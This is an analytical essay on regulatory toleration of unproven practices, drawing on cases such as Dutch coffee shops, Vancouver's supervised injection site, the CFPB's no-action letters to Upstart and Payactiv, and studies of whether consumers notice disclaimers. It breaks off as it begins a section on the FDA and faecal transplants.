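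The first argument for toleration therefore worked for only half of the trade, because officials could inspect and close shops but the growers stayed hidden. The argument from personal risk is also incomplete, since customers accept the risks of the drug but people who live beside an illegal growing operation have not agreed to the risks it creates. The criteria have also lasted for decades without resolving the contradiction over supply, so toleration did not keep the policy as flexible as its defenders would hope.

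### The controlled-supply experiment

The Dutch government is now testing a legal supply. Since 7 April 2025, coffee shops in ten municipalities have had to sell only cannabis from licensed growers. Officials tolerated illegal hashish until 1 September because they were unsure that growers could produce enough, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Background information and experiment design*. DutchNews.nl's *One year of “legal” Dutch cannabis, with no signs of crime* reports that the experiment covers 80 shops and runs until 2029. Inspectors made 375 visits to coffee shops in 2025, up from eight in 2023.

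The first results came out in September 2026 in RAND's *Onderzoek Experiment gesloten coffeeshopketen*. Researchers compared the ten municipalities with ten others that kept the old policy. They measured each group's change from a baseline so that they would not mistake a nationwide trend for an effect of the experiment. They counted visitors at 143 shops, surveyed 865 customers and 441 people who lived or worked nearby, and interviewed 85 growers, shop owners, officials and others involved.

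Legal supply seems workable, though shops initially ran short of products, especially hashish. The price of weed fell more in the experimental municipalities than in the others, while hashish became more expensive. Customers appeared to buy more weed per visit, but the researchers found no significant change in how often people used cannabis, in their health or in problematic use. Neighbours in the experimental municipalities reported slightly more nuisance, with no clear sign that the experiment had caused it. The illegal market continued much as before, mainly because it was cheaper and sold larger quantities.

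These findings are very early. In the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie bij onderzoek ‘Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen’* (2026), a letter to parliament, ministers wrote that the findings are based on only about three months of exposure. Participants also raised a new concern that shops in the experiment now offer many more edibles, vapes and concentrates, and that customers don't always know how strong these are. The ministers have asked for extra research on these products.

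Members of parliament asked which indicators would decide whether the experiment had succeeded. The ministers replied that they had set none, because the situation was too complex and unpredictable and the aim was to gain new insights. They will choose a policy after the final report. The lack of an agreed test is a serious weakness, because a future government could read the same results as grounds for extending legal supply or for ending it.

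The experiment also can't show whether coffee shops were a good idea. Both groups of municipalities have them, so it compares legal with illegal supply and can't test the hope that shops keep cannabis users away from heroin dealers. It does support the claim that people can learn from real use, since no laboratory could have shown what customers would do when their shop changed suppliers. But half a century of toleration did not produce this comparison; the government had to change the rules in some places and not in others.

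### Vancouver's supervised injection site

Insite, North America's first legal supervised injection site, opened in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside in September 2003. Visitors bring their own illegal drugs and inject them with clean equipment while nurses stand by. The federal health minister used a power under Canadian drug law to exempt Insite from the ban on possession, on condition that researchers study it. This was conditional permission rather than toleration in the strict sense.

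The case for letting the site keep operating openly is unusually strong here. The neighbourhood had about 5,000 people who injected drugs, many of them in public. They would have continued without the site, so visitors were mostly choosing where to inject. It is hard to see how a room with a nurse would be more dangerous than the places they would otherwise have used.

It is much harder to tell how many lives the site saved. The main study, *Reduction in overdose mortality* (Marshall, Milloy and colleagues, 2011), used coroners' records of all 290 accidental deaths from illegal drug overdoses in Vancouver from 2001 to 2005. It compared death rates before and after the site opened, both within 500 metres of the site and in the rest of the city. The researchers chose that distance in advance because over 70% of daily visitors lived within it.

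| | Within 500 metres | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before opening (2.7 years) | 56 | 113 |
| Deaths after opening (2.3 years) | 33 | 88 |
| Yearly deaths per 100,000 people, before | 253.8 | 7.6 |
| Yearly deaths per 100,000 people, after | 165.1 | 6.9 |
| Fall in the death rate | 35.0% | 9.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for the fall | 0.0% to 57.7% | −19.8% to 31.4% |

If the rate near the site had fallen by only 9.3%, about 46 people would have died there in the second period instead of 33, a difference of nearly six deaths a year. But the confidence interval for the actual fall reaches down to zero, so the fall is only just statistically significant. The estimate also depends on census figures showing that the local population grew by 14%. If the population at risk stayed the same, the fall is 30% and no longer statistically significant, although a separate test comparing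 individual city blocks still found a decline.

Marshall and colleagues checked several other explanations and found no sign that methadone treatment had expanded faster near the site, that the drug supply had changed much or that many drug users had moved away. The rest of the city is still a poor comparison, because its death rate was more than 30 times lower to begin with. An exceptionally high death rate in one neighbourhood may well fall for local reasons unrelated to the site.

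The size of the effect is also puzzling, because Insite had only 12 seats. *Mitigating the heroin crisis in Baltimore, MD, USA* describes a rival estimate by Andresen and Boyd, who assumed that a site hosting 5% of injections would prevent 5% of deaths, or about one a year. For the true figure to be near six, Insite would have to attract the people most likely to overdose or make its visitors safer when they inject elsewhere. Both are possible, since earlier research found that the site drew people at higher risk of overdose, and staff teach visitors, for example, to try a small dose first.

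The evaluators were not neutral about the policy. On the day the study came out, their institution said in a press release, the BC Centre on Substance Use's *Landmark study* (2011), that the evidence "demands that federal Conservatives drop their opposition". This is a reason to want independent confirmation of the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong. A later review of reviews, *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, rated the certainty of the evidence on such sites as very low to low.

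The evidence about what happens inside the sites is better. White and Caudarella (2026), in *Supervised Consumption Sites*, report more than 60,000 overdoses in Canadian sites between 2017 and 2024 and no deaths on the premises. The total is not a count of lives saved, because most of these overdoses would probably not have been fatal elsewhere and one person can overdose several times, but the staff have very likely saved some lives. White and Caudarella consider it less clear whether the sites reduce overdoses in the surrounding area.

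### Did the exemption send a message of approval?

Opponents objected that when a government exempts a place from drug law, it tells people that injecting drugs is acceptable. Alberta's government now makes a related complaint, that the sites enable drug use.

Supporters can reply that the exemption covered one building, came with a study and served people who already injected. If it had encouraged drug use, drug use should have increased. Marshall and colleagues report that among drug users in the neighbourhood, the share injecting heroin daily was 24% in 2001 and 25% in 2005, while the share injecting cocaine daily went from 17% to 15%. White and Caudarella say there is no evidence that the sites increase drug use.

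This is a good reply to the claim about behaviour, at least for existing users. It is weaker for teenagers or others who might form a more relaxed view of drugs and act on it years later. It also doesn't show whether people believed the government approved, since they could have believed that without injecting drugs.

The non-profit organisation that runs Insite and two of the site's users sued after a new federal government let the exemption expire in June 2008. On 30 September 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously ordered the health minister to exempt the site (Eisen, 2011, *Canada (Attorney General) v PHS Community Services*). The Court left the drug law standing but found the minister's refusal arbitrary, because the law exists to protect health and safety and the exemption served both. According to the Asper Centre, a constitutional law centre in Toronto, the Court also held that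 denying people life-saving services was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of a uniform drug policy. The refusal was therefore unjustified even if the exemption blurred the government's message about drugs.

Before 2011 a minister could close Insite by letting its exemption expire, but afterwards the exemption rested on a court order. Supporters would say that a trial with good results should end this way. But a cautious minister could also conclude that the safest way to keep control is not to allow a trial at all.

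### How Canadian provinces treat the sites now

The 2011 ruling protected Insite from federal drug law, but a site also needs money and a building. In 2025 and 2026, several provinces used that dependence to close sites without having to prove that the sites do harm.

Alberta closed two sites in 2025, one in Red Deer and one at the Edmonton hospital where Shaw had been a patient. On 30 June 2026 it closed the only sites in Calgary and Lethbridge, leaving three in the province (Patterson, 2026, *Calgary, Lethbridge supervised consumption sites close, province shifts to treatment*). Hennig reports 39,696 visits to the Lethbridge site and 36,312 to the Calgary site in the first ten months of 2025. A man who said staff at both sites had saved him from overdoses asked a court to delay the closures, but the judge refused.

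Ontario banned supervised consumption sites within 200 metres of schools and child-care centres in 2024 and forced nine to close in April 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it would stop funding the rest, and it is replacing them with treatment hubs that the government describes as abstinence-based. Two privately funded sites in Toronto were unaffected, according to CityNews' *Harm reduction advocates call Ford government decision to end consumption site funding* (2026), so a site can still operate in Ontario if someone other than the province pays for it.

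Advocates point to the rise in suspected drug poisonings after the first Ontario closures. Global News' *As clock ticks down for Ontario consumption sites* reports that ambulance crews treated 604 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,024 in the third. The rise is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the closures were to blame, because the drug supply can change just as quickly. In British Columbia, overdose deaths fell from 2,318 in 2024 to 1,820 in 2025. A fair test would compare neighbourhoods that lost a site with similar ones that kept theirs, much as Marshall and colleagues compared areas when Insite opened.

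British Columbia has been more hesitant. In 2016 a provincial minister ordered the creation of simpler "overdose prevention sites", which the province called "a temporary measure". They are now in their eleventh year, and a new government wants to review them, according to *The Order Behind Downtown Eastside Overdose Prevention Sites* (2026). The only public site in Vancouver's city centre closed in January 2026. It had recorded 149,603 visits and 480 overdoses since 2021. The health authority announced a replacement in May. Three weeks later, after the city and local businesses objected, the province put the replacement on hold, and it later cancelled the plan.

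Global News' *Vancouver drug advocates open pop-up overdose prevention sites* reports that activists then set up improvised services outside the vacant building. This fits the argument that the practice will go on anyway, but only for the people who turn up. A count taken on the pavement would miss former visitors who now inject alone at home.

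## The case that permission is read as approval

In the dispute over Insite's exemption, figures on drug use could not show whether people in Vancouver thought the government approved of injecting. Critics of toleration believe that people usually take toleration as approval, whatever officials intend. Some argue from the public meaning of official acts, and others from what a sensible observer can infer when a regulator does nothing.

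### What official acts express

Legal scholars call the first approach the expressive theory of law. In a well-known version from 2000, Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes argue that the meaning of an official act depends on how the community can reasonably understand it, and that the officials' private intentions don't settle it. Similarly, a host who seats one guest at a separate table insults him, even if she only wanted to save space.

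American judges used a similar idea in cases about religion. In *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984), which concerned a city's nativity scene, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked whether the display sent a message that the government endorsed a religion. A city could fail her test without meaning to endorse a religion. The Supreme Court abandoned the test in 2022, after decades of complaints that judges applied it inconsistently.

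A no-action letter looks much like an approval. A firm applies for it, officials study the application, and the agency announces the result in a press release that names the firm. Officials can state that they do not endorse the product, but readers will weigh that statement against everything else they see.

Matthew Adler, a sceptic about expressive theories, argued that an act's meaning has no moral weight apart from its effects. He seems to be right about safety regulation. If a letter sounds like an endorsement but changes nobody's behaviour, it is hard to say who has been wronged. The expressive theory explains why officials can't fix the problem just by having the right intentions, but it doesn't predict how many people will misread the officials or by how much.

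### What an observer can infer

According to the signalling argument, if a regulator stops some bad practices and tolerates all others, its toleration of a particular practice is some evidence that the practice is sound, even if the regulator never says so.

Suppose a regulator oversees 200 practices, 100 sound and 100 unsound, and tolerates 80 of the sound ones and 50 of the unsound ones. Of the 130 tolerated practices, 80 are sound, so an observer who learns that a practice is tolerated should raise his confidence that it is sound from 50% to about 62%. If he mistakes toleration for a strict approval, which 95 of the sound practices and only 20 of the unsound ones would pass, he will raise it to about 83% (95 out of 115).

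| What the observer thinks the regulator does | Belief if half of all practices are sound | Belief if one in ten is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Does not screen at all | 50% | 10% |
| Tolerates 80% of sound and 50% of unsound practices | 62% | 15% |
| Approves 95% of sound and 20% of unsound practices | 83% | 35% |

A disclaimer should lower people's belief that a practice is sound from 83% to 62%, but not all the way back to 50%, because toleration by a regulator that screens practices is weak evidence of soundness. If officials have weeded out the worst cases, "We have not evaluated this practice" could therefore make people too doubtful. Ideally, agencies would state in the disclaimer how much screening they did, but they rarely do.

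How much people can justifiably infer from an agency's inaction also depends on the agency. The federal trucking agency, for example, lets so many violations pass that its inaction is very weak evidence. But most observers don't know how strict an agency is and have to guess.

Toleration can also hurt firms that don't have it. By the figures above, an observer who believes that a rival applied for the same treatment and was refused should lower his belief in the rival's product from 50% to 29%. He should not lower it if the rival never applied. A letter to one firm can therefore give it an advantage even when every competitor's product is equally good.

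### Upstart's no-action letters

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ran into all of these problems with Upstart, a California company that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. A lending model is only loosely a safety practice, since lenders use it to reduce defaults, while the bureau's main concern was that it might discriminate. But the case is especially useful because many people wrote down what they thought the bureau's letter meant.

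Upstart's model considers an applicant's education and employment history as well as credit score and income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, and it was unclear how the law applied to such a model. In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, in which staff said they had no present intent to recommend action against Upstart under the Act. Upstart agreed to report on its loan decisions and on how it dealt with risks to consumers. The bureau said in its announcement that the letter was not an endorsement "of any particular variables or modeling techniques".

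Readers noticed the disclaimer. A law firm's note on Mondaq, *CFPB issues first no-action letter to online lender using alternative data*, said the bureau "went to great lengths to limit the effect of the letter". Fintech Nexus, a trade publication, quoted the disclaimer, then wrote that the letter could end, for now, the industry's "whispers" that Upstart might get into trouble with the bureau. Upstart called the letter "a significant leap forward for the lending industry".

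Fintech Nexus was not wrong, since the letter did make action by this one agency less likely while it lasted. A reader would be mistaken only in concluding that the bureau had found the model lawful, but a trade journalist writing about "whispers" makes that mistake very easy.

### How a caveat disappeared in 2019

The clearest misreading came two years later. In 2019 the bureau published figures from Upstart's reports in the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its own model with a hypothetical traditional one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. By its calculations:

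- Its model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower.
- It approved people with middling credit scores (620 to 660) about twice as often.
- It approved applicants under 25 about 32% more often, and those with incomes below $50,000 about 13% more often.
- Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group that it tested.

The bureau said that Upstart had supplied these results and that bureau staff had not replicated them. It also repeated that it did not endorse the company or its products.

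Upstart announced the news the same day. "According to the CFPB", it wrote, its model approved 27% more borrowers than traditional lending models. The figures were Upstart's own, and it had sent them to the bureau. *CFPB publishes update on credit access*, from the credit union trade association NAFCU, went further and described them as "the bureau's testing results", although the bureau had done no testing.

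These two retellings are better evidence of legitimation than anything the bureau later collected, because anyone can compare them with the original. The bureau's wording was clear, but people who read only the retellings never saw it. The bureau also made it easy to mistake permission for approval by publishing a company's favourable results on an official website.

The results may still be accurate. Upstart (2020) reported in its application for a second letter that the advantage had grown, with its model approving 44% more consumers in 2019 than a traditional model, at rates 4.79 percentage points lower. But Upstart designed the traditional model itself, approximating the variables that lenders use. A bank's real model might have performed better, and nobody outside the company had checked.

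### The second letter and the stock market

The bureau briefly extended the first letter in September 2020 and replaced it on 30 November with a broader 36-month letter. While the second letter was in force, the bureau would not act against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or under its power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) explains.

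Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks later, on 16 December 2020. In 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans through the platform, worth $11.8 billion. The CFPB later wrote in its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) that other companies had similar models, but that Upstart became a market leader after it received the first letter. It added that outside observers appeared to have read the letter as an endorsement.

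This evidence is suggestive but weak. Upstart might have grown just as fast without the letter, since interest rates were very low and investors were eager to buy shares in technology companies. The bureau cited one Harvard Business School working paper to show that observers misread the letter, and offered no survey of borrowers, banks or investors. Banks deciding whether to use Upstart's model had good reason to care about the letter, so it plausibly affected them, but it is hard to imagine many borrowers choosing a loan because of it.

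The account of harm also comes largely from the bureau itself, which had changed leadership since issuing the two letters. Rohit Chopra, the director who signed the order ending the second letter, disagreed with his predecessors about what the agency should do for individual firms. He may have been right, but he was not a neutral judge of their policy.

### What the monitor found about Black applicants

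In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders who used educational data charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions more than similar applicants from other schools. Upstart disputed this. On 1 December 2020, the day after the bureau issued the second letter, Upstart signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let a law firm test its model.

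Relman Colfax published its last findings in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It had looked for two kinds of prohibited discrimination. The first is using a variable that works mainly as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. It found no quantitative evidence that Upstart's variables did this, but warned that its method could miss stand-ins that the model created by combining several variables.

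A model can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group and the lender could meet its business needs with a less harmful model. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by a comparison group's rate and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a gap large enough to matter. If 50% of white applicants got loans, a rate below 45% for Black applicants would cross that line. The monitor found significant approval gaps for Black applicants but stressed that such gaps are common in credit models and do not by themselves prove a violation. But it identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap and would probably have been workable.

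Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its test for whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Suppose Upstart's model scores 100 for accuracy, but chance alone could move the score anywhere between 97 and 103. The monitor would generally accept an alternative that scored 98. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, and that difference could be statistically reliable even if it was small. It argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably worse, and that the lenders and investors who fund it are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor was not persuaded but conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

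Upstart also defended its wider record in a statement reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, calling the gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" and its model one of the fairest available. Before testing began, it had stopped grouping colleges by average admissions test scores. It had also adjusted its treatment of colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that these colleges counted the same, on average, as others.

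The monitor's findings and the results that the bureau published in 2019 can both be true, although they appear to contradict each other. In the 2019 results, Upstart reported no disparities that called for further analysis under its compliance plan. Upstart had tested whether its model produced larger gaps than a traditional model, whereas the monitor compared groups of applicants with each other. A model can pass the first test and fail the second if traditional lending already has large gaps. A reader who took the bureau's 2019 post as an official finding of fairness would have missed this difference.

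The bureau's own 2025 account was selective too. It quoted the monitor on the gaps for Black applicants but left out that such gaps alone do not show a violation and that the monitor had found no evidence of proxies for race.

### Why the bureau ended the letter

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, according to the CFPB. The bureau asked for more time to study them. Upstart preferred to give up the letter so that it could change the model quickly, and the bureau terminated it in June. (Software often changes faster than a permission can keep up.)

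In explaining its order, the bureau warned that the public could misconstrue the letter as a finding that Upstart's model complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It said it had not endorsed the model or "performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether the model broke the law. If it kept the letter in force, the risk of misreading would require it to monitor the model more rigorously, which would take more time and staff.

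The bureau had offered Upstart toleration partly because it did not yet know how the law applied. Once it worried that people would treat the letter as a verdict, it felt obliged to do much of the work that a real verdict would require. If this happens every time, agencies lose one of the main advantages of toleration, which is that they can grant it before they have the evidence or staff to judge.

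In a blog post quoted by Banking Dive, Upstart thanked the bureau's staff and said that the process "has made us a better company". Upstart did not claim that the bureau had treated it badly, but maintained that it had designed its fair-lending programme to meet or exceed the bureau's standards.

In 2017 the bureau denied endorsing anything, which left readers to guess how closely it had examined the model. In 2022 it said it had not done the analysis. That was much more informative, but it came nearly five years late and in an order ending the letter.

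### Payactiv and the word "approved"

Payactiv sells "earned wage access", which lets employees draw wages they have already earned without waiting for payday. Companies in this business present it as a safer choice than expensive short-term credit. In December 2020 the bureau gave Payactiv a "sandbox approval order", which temporarily protected it from liability under the Truth in Lending Act for certain products.

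This was more than toleration. Under the sandbox policy, the bureau concluded that the described parts of a product complied with a particular law, but not that the product was good for workers. The trade press sometimes confused the two conclusions, as PYMNTS's *CFPB OKs Payactiv As First Earned Wage Access Provider* does from the headline onwards. Even Bloomberg Law, a specialist legal outlet, mistakenly called the order a no-action letter in *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022).

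In October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals objected to the substance of the CFPB's decision and urged it to regulate earned wage access as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). On 3 June 2022, the CFPB told Payactiv that it might end the approval order because the company had made public statements "wrongly suggesting a CFPB endorsement of its products". Payactiv replied on 21 June that it planned to change its fees and asked the CFPB to end the order, which the CFPB did on 30 June.

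Payactiv said it had already dealt with this problem. According to American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv's sandbox approval order*, the company had talked to the bureau and in early 2021 changed its product's description from "CFPB-approved" to having an "approval order from CFPB".

An ordinary customer would struggle to see any difference, but the second phrase was literally accurate because the bureau itself had named the document an approval order. The bureau had some reason to complain about Payactiv's marketing, but the title it chose was almost guaranteed to mislead.

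### The rules of 2019, 2022 and 2025

The CFPB adopted its first policy on no-action letters in 2016. In September 2019 it revised that policy and created the sandbox. In May 2022, under Chopra, it called both programmes ineffective and complained that some firms had claimed benefits that it "expressly did not" confer, as Banking Dive later recalled. It rescinded the policies from 30 September that year because, according to its *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022), they had not produced innovation that helped consumers and fell short on transparency and public participation.

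On 10 January 2025, ten days before a change of president, the bureau brought both programmes back with new conditions. Several were clearly a response to Upstart and Payactiv:

- Recipients could not advertise that they had an approval or a letter. The bureau called such marketing "inherently deceptive".
- It would not grant an approval on any topic to only one firm, and it would invite the applicant's competitors to apply.
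- It would publish applications and take comments for 60 days.
- An approval would lapse automatically if the firm materially changed its product without permission.

The advertising ban directly addresses the problem that arose in 2019, when a company repeated a careful official statement without its caveats. The rule on single firms would also have weakened the false signal about competitors. But neither rule could have stopped journalists from writing headlines, and a company that sells shares would probably still have to tell investors about an important letter from its regulator. The bureau also kept calling its sandbox document an "Approval" while forbidding recipients to advertise that they had one.

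The bureau withdrew both policies before anyone could find out whether these conditions worked. The two policies were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025, under the new administration, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*. They had lasted four months, and public comments would have taken two of those months for even the earliest applicant. The bureau said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but firms were left without a published policy for either instrument.

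The underlying legal questions have also changed. The bureau has since issued an advisory opinion that earned wage access products are not loans (PYMNTS, *CFPB Says Earned Wage Access Products Are Not Loans*), so other firms may no longer need the special treatment that Payactiv had. In November 2025 it proposed ending liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. NCRC (2025), a coalition of community organisations, objected. Under such a rule, gaps like those the monitor found would no longer be a possible violation of the Act, regardless of how the public had understood the letter.

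### Do people notice disclaimers?

The Upstart case shows that some companies and journalists dropped a disclaimer, but not how ordinary people react to one they have read. Most research on that question comes from medicine and food, where people often start out overestimating how much officials have checked.

In a 2002 Harris Interactive poll of about 1,000 American adults, 59% wrongly believed that a government agency such as the FDA must approve vitamins and food supplements before companies can sell them. Ashar and colleagues (2007) tested 335 physicians in hospital training programmes and found that about a third did not know that companies can sell supplements without FDA approval.

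People misjudge drug advertising in the same way. Bell, Kravitz and Wilkes (1999) surveyed 329 adults in Sacramento, California. Half wrongly thought that drug companies had to submit their advertisements for government approval first, and 43% wrongly thought that only "completely safe" drugs could be advertised to the public. Like the observer who assumes strict screening and ends up at 83%, many people evidently assume that an official has looked at anything on sale or on television.

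Congress tried to keep people from mistaking permission to sell dietary supplements for approval of them. Since the 1990s, a company that claims a supplement supports some function of the body, such as memory, has had to add that the claim "has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration". This disclaimer seems to have little effect. When Dodge and Kaufman (2007) tested it on labels, it did not noticeably change how safe or effective people thought the product was. Kesselheim and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and stated their conclusion in their title: *Mandatory Disclaimers On Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate The Intended Issues*.

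One reason is that the disclaimer is usually in small print near a much bolder claim. Another is that it is ambiguous, since "has not been evaluated" might mean that the evidence is poor, that officials are busy or that the product is too harmless to need evaluation.

### Grades for evidence

The FDA has also tried to tell people how strong the evidence is. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not ban certain health claims as misleading without considering whether a disclaimer would fix the problem. The agency then allowed "qualified" health claims and sorted them into levels by the strength of the science. If the evidence was weaker, a company had to state that the research was limited or inconclusive.

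Kapsak and colleagues (2008) tested these claims in an internet survey of 5,642 adults. Some people read the qualifications in words alone, while others saw a graphic like a school report card, with a letter grade. Readers of the words had trouble telling the four levels apart. The report card worked better, but people let the grade for the evidence influence their opinion of the food itself, including its quality and safety.

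In 2005, FDA researchers Brenda Derby and Alan Levy also found that consumers thought some graded claims were better supported than ungraded ones, although the agency reserved ungraded claims for the strongest evidence. Consumers apparently took the grade as a sign that an official had assessed the claim. A regulator that uses grades to communicate its doubts can therefore appear to vouch for the product.

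### Explaining what is unknown

Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) recruited 2,944 adults from a national panel for a randomised trial of how people choose between approved drugs. Before the test, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

Participants then imagined choosing between a drug shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol, and between a heartburn drug approved eight years earlier and a new one. A third of them received no explanation. Another third read a brief explanation that lower cholesterol does not always mean fewer heart attacks, or that the safety of a new drug takes time to establish. The rest read the same explanation plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

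| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The explanations changed what 12% of people chose in the first decision and 19% in the second, and the advice had no further effect. These are large effects for a sentence or two, but almost half of those who read about the uncertain safety of new drugs still picked the new one. Participants also read the explanation as they chose, with no advertisement competing for their attention, so a disclaimer in a government press release is much less likely to change people's choices.

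Official wording can also raise people's confidence in a product. In an online study, Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015) showed about 600 people a description of a newly approved cancer drug. Of those who read only the facts, 11% thought the drug was very or completely effective. Adding the word "breakthrough", a term the FDA uses for drugs that look promising in early studies, roughly doubled that share.

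None of these researchers tested a no-action letter, so applying their results to one takes some guesswork, but the results are fairly consistent. A bare denial of endorsement has little effect. Grades help people rank the evidence but can themselves look like official approval. A short explanation of exactly what had not been shown, placed where people were making the decision, partly reduced misreading. For Upstart, that would have meant saying in 2017, wherever the company mentioned the letter, that the CFPB had not determined whether the model discriminated. As for conduct, the most promising idea is to bar firms from using a letter in their advertising, but the bureau withdrew that rule before anyone could test it.

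## The case for allowing unproven practices only inside a study

Even a disclaimer that everyone understands doesn't show whether a practice works. Some critics of toleration therefore worry less about misleading the public than about hindering research. They argue that people who can get a treatment freely have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Officials may say they are waiting for evidence while their policy discourages anyone from producing it. These critics would allow an unvalidated practice *only in research*, meaning that people could use it only by enrolling in a study of it.

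Toleration can also discourage suppliers from testing what they sell. Lietzan (2019), in *Access Before Evidence and the Price of the FDA's New Drug Authorities*, explains that an American drug company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, which it normally recovers by charging a high price while the FDA keeps copies off the market for a time. But if patients already have a cheap, untested version, the company must compete with it, and the public later sees only a sudden price rise. Lietzan reports that thousands of prescription drugs are already sold in the United States without approval, and many have been for half a century or longer.

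Lietzan calls these cases "access-before-evidence scenarios". Faecal transplants are one example. Ossorio and Zhou (2019), in *FMT and Microbial Medical Products*, argue that the evidence for these transplants is of low quality, and they want the FDA to enforce existing law in a way that rewards suppliers for running good randomised trials.

### How Britain restricts treatments to research

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. Besides yes and no, it has two options in between. Under "only in research", the health service pays for the treatment only when the patient is in a study. Under "approval with research", all suitable patients can have it while a study continues.

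The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues (2012) set out seven questions to help NICE decide whether to approve a treatment. The first is whether the treatment looks worth its cost on present evidence. The most important one for toleration, later in the list, is whether researchers could still do the study if everyone had access to the treatment. If they could, approval with research gives patients the treatment and still produces the evidence. If they couldn't, NICE has to weigh the benefit to patients now against the value of the lost evidence to later patients.

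A treatment that looks beneficial on average can still belong only in research. Claxton and colleagues ask whether early use would create costs that nobody could recover. A hospital that buys an expensive machine for a new treatment can't get all its money back if a study shows the treatment fails, so waiting may be better even if wide access wouldn't harm the study.

NICE decides what the health service pays for, not what is legal, so patients who can afford a restricted treatment can sometimes still buy it. A safety regulator that limits a practice to research usually stops everyone outside the research from using it, so it needs a stronger justification. Approval with research is also a form of endorsement, unlike toleration. But both NICE and a safety regulator have to compare what people gain from early access with what they lose if the evidence comes late.

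### A worked comparison

Suppose there is a 60% chance that every use of a new practice gains one unit of health and a 40% chance that every use loses one. People would use it 1,000 times a year for ten years.

If officials allow the practice and nobody ever studies it, the expected gain is 0.2 units per use, or 2,000 units over the ten years, compared with zero under a permanent ban.

Now suppose officials allow the practice only in a two-year study small enough that its own gains and losses can be ignored. There is a 60% chance that the practice turns out to be good, in which case it gains 1,000 units a year for the remaining eight years. If it turns out to be bad, officials don't allow it and nothing is lost. The expected gain is therefore 4,800 units.

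Under toleration, people gain an expected 200 units a year while they wait. If the evidence arrives after T years, there is again a 60% chance that people carry on and gain 1,000 units a year for the rest of the decade. The total is:

200T + 600(10 − T) = 6,000 − 400T

| Policy | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 0 |
| Toleration, no evidence ever | 2,000 |
| Toleration, evidence after 5 years | 4,000 |
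| Only in research, evidence after 2 years | 4,800 |
| Toleration, evidence after 3 years | 4,800 |
| Toleration, evidence after 2 years | 5,200 |

Toleration is therefore the better policy only if the evidence arrives under it in less than three years. It is much better if open access doesn't slow the study, and much worse if it stops people from enrolling.

Which policy is better depends heavily on p, the probability that the practice is good. Toleration is better if gathering evidence under it takes less than p/(1 − p) times as long as the restricted study. At 60%, that limit is one and a half times as long, or three years. At 80%, it is four times as long, or eight years. Above about 83%, toleration is better even if no evidence arrives during the decade.

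The size of the possible harm matters too. If a bad practice does only a tenth of a unit of harm per use, toleration without any evidence is worth 5,600 units, more than the restricted study. The case for allowing a practice only in research is therefore weak when the practice is at worst a harmless waste of time, unless it is expensive or keeps people from something better.

The example also assumes that the study's result is correct, that people take up a good practice as soon as the results are published, and that nobody breaks the rules in the meantime. The last assumption is doubtful for faecal transplants, because Grigoryan, Shen and colleagues describe people who do the procedure themselves, often without a clinician.

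The most important assumption is that people will stop using a practice once they know it is harmful. A practice already in wide use might instead continue for the rest of the decade. If toleration produces evidence in two years, its advantage over the restricted study is only 400 units, and a one-in-eight chance that a harmful practice continues this way would eliminate that advantage.

D'Alembert's objection to Bernoulli's averages also applies here, because a patient who is dying now gains nothing from evidence that arrives in two years. If the practice is good, the people who would have used it during those two years lose a total of 2,000 units so that others can be more certain.

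### The FDA's decision on faecal transplants

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that can take over the gut after antibiotics have killed its competitors. It causes severe diarrhoea that often returns after treatment, and after three episodes the chance of another is about 65%. Wang (2022), in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, estimates that it is associated with 12,800 American deaths a year, though other estimates are as high as 30,000. In a faecal transplant, a doctor puts processed stool from a healthy donor into the patient's gut to restore a normal mix of bacteria.

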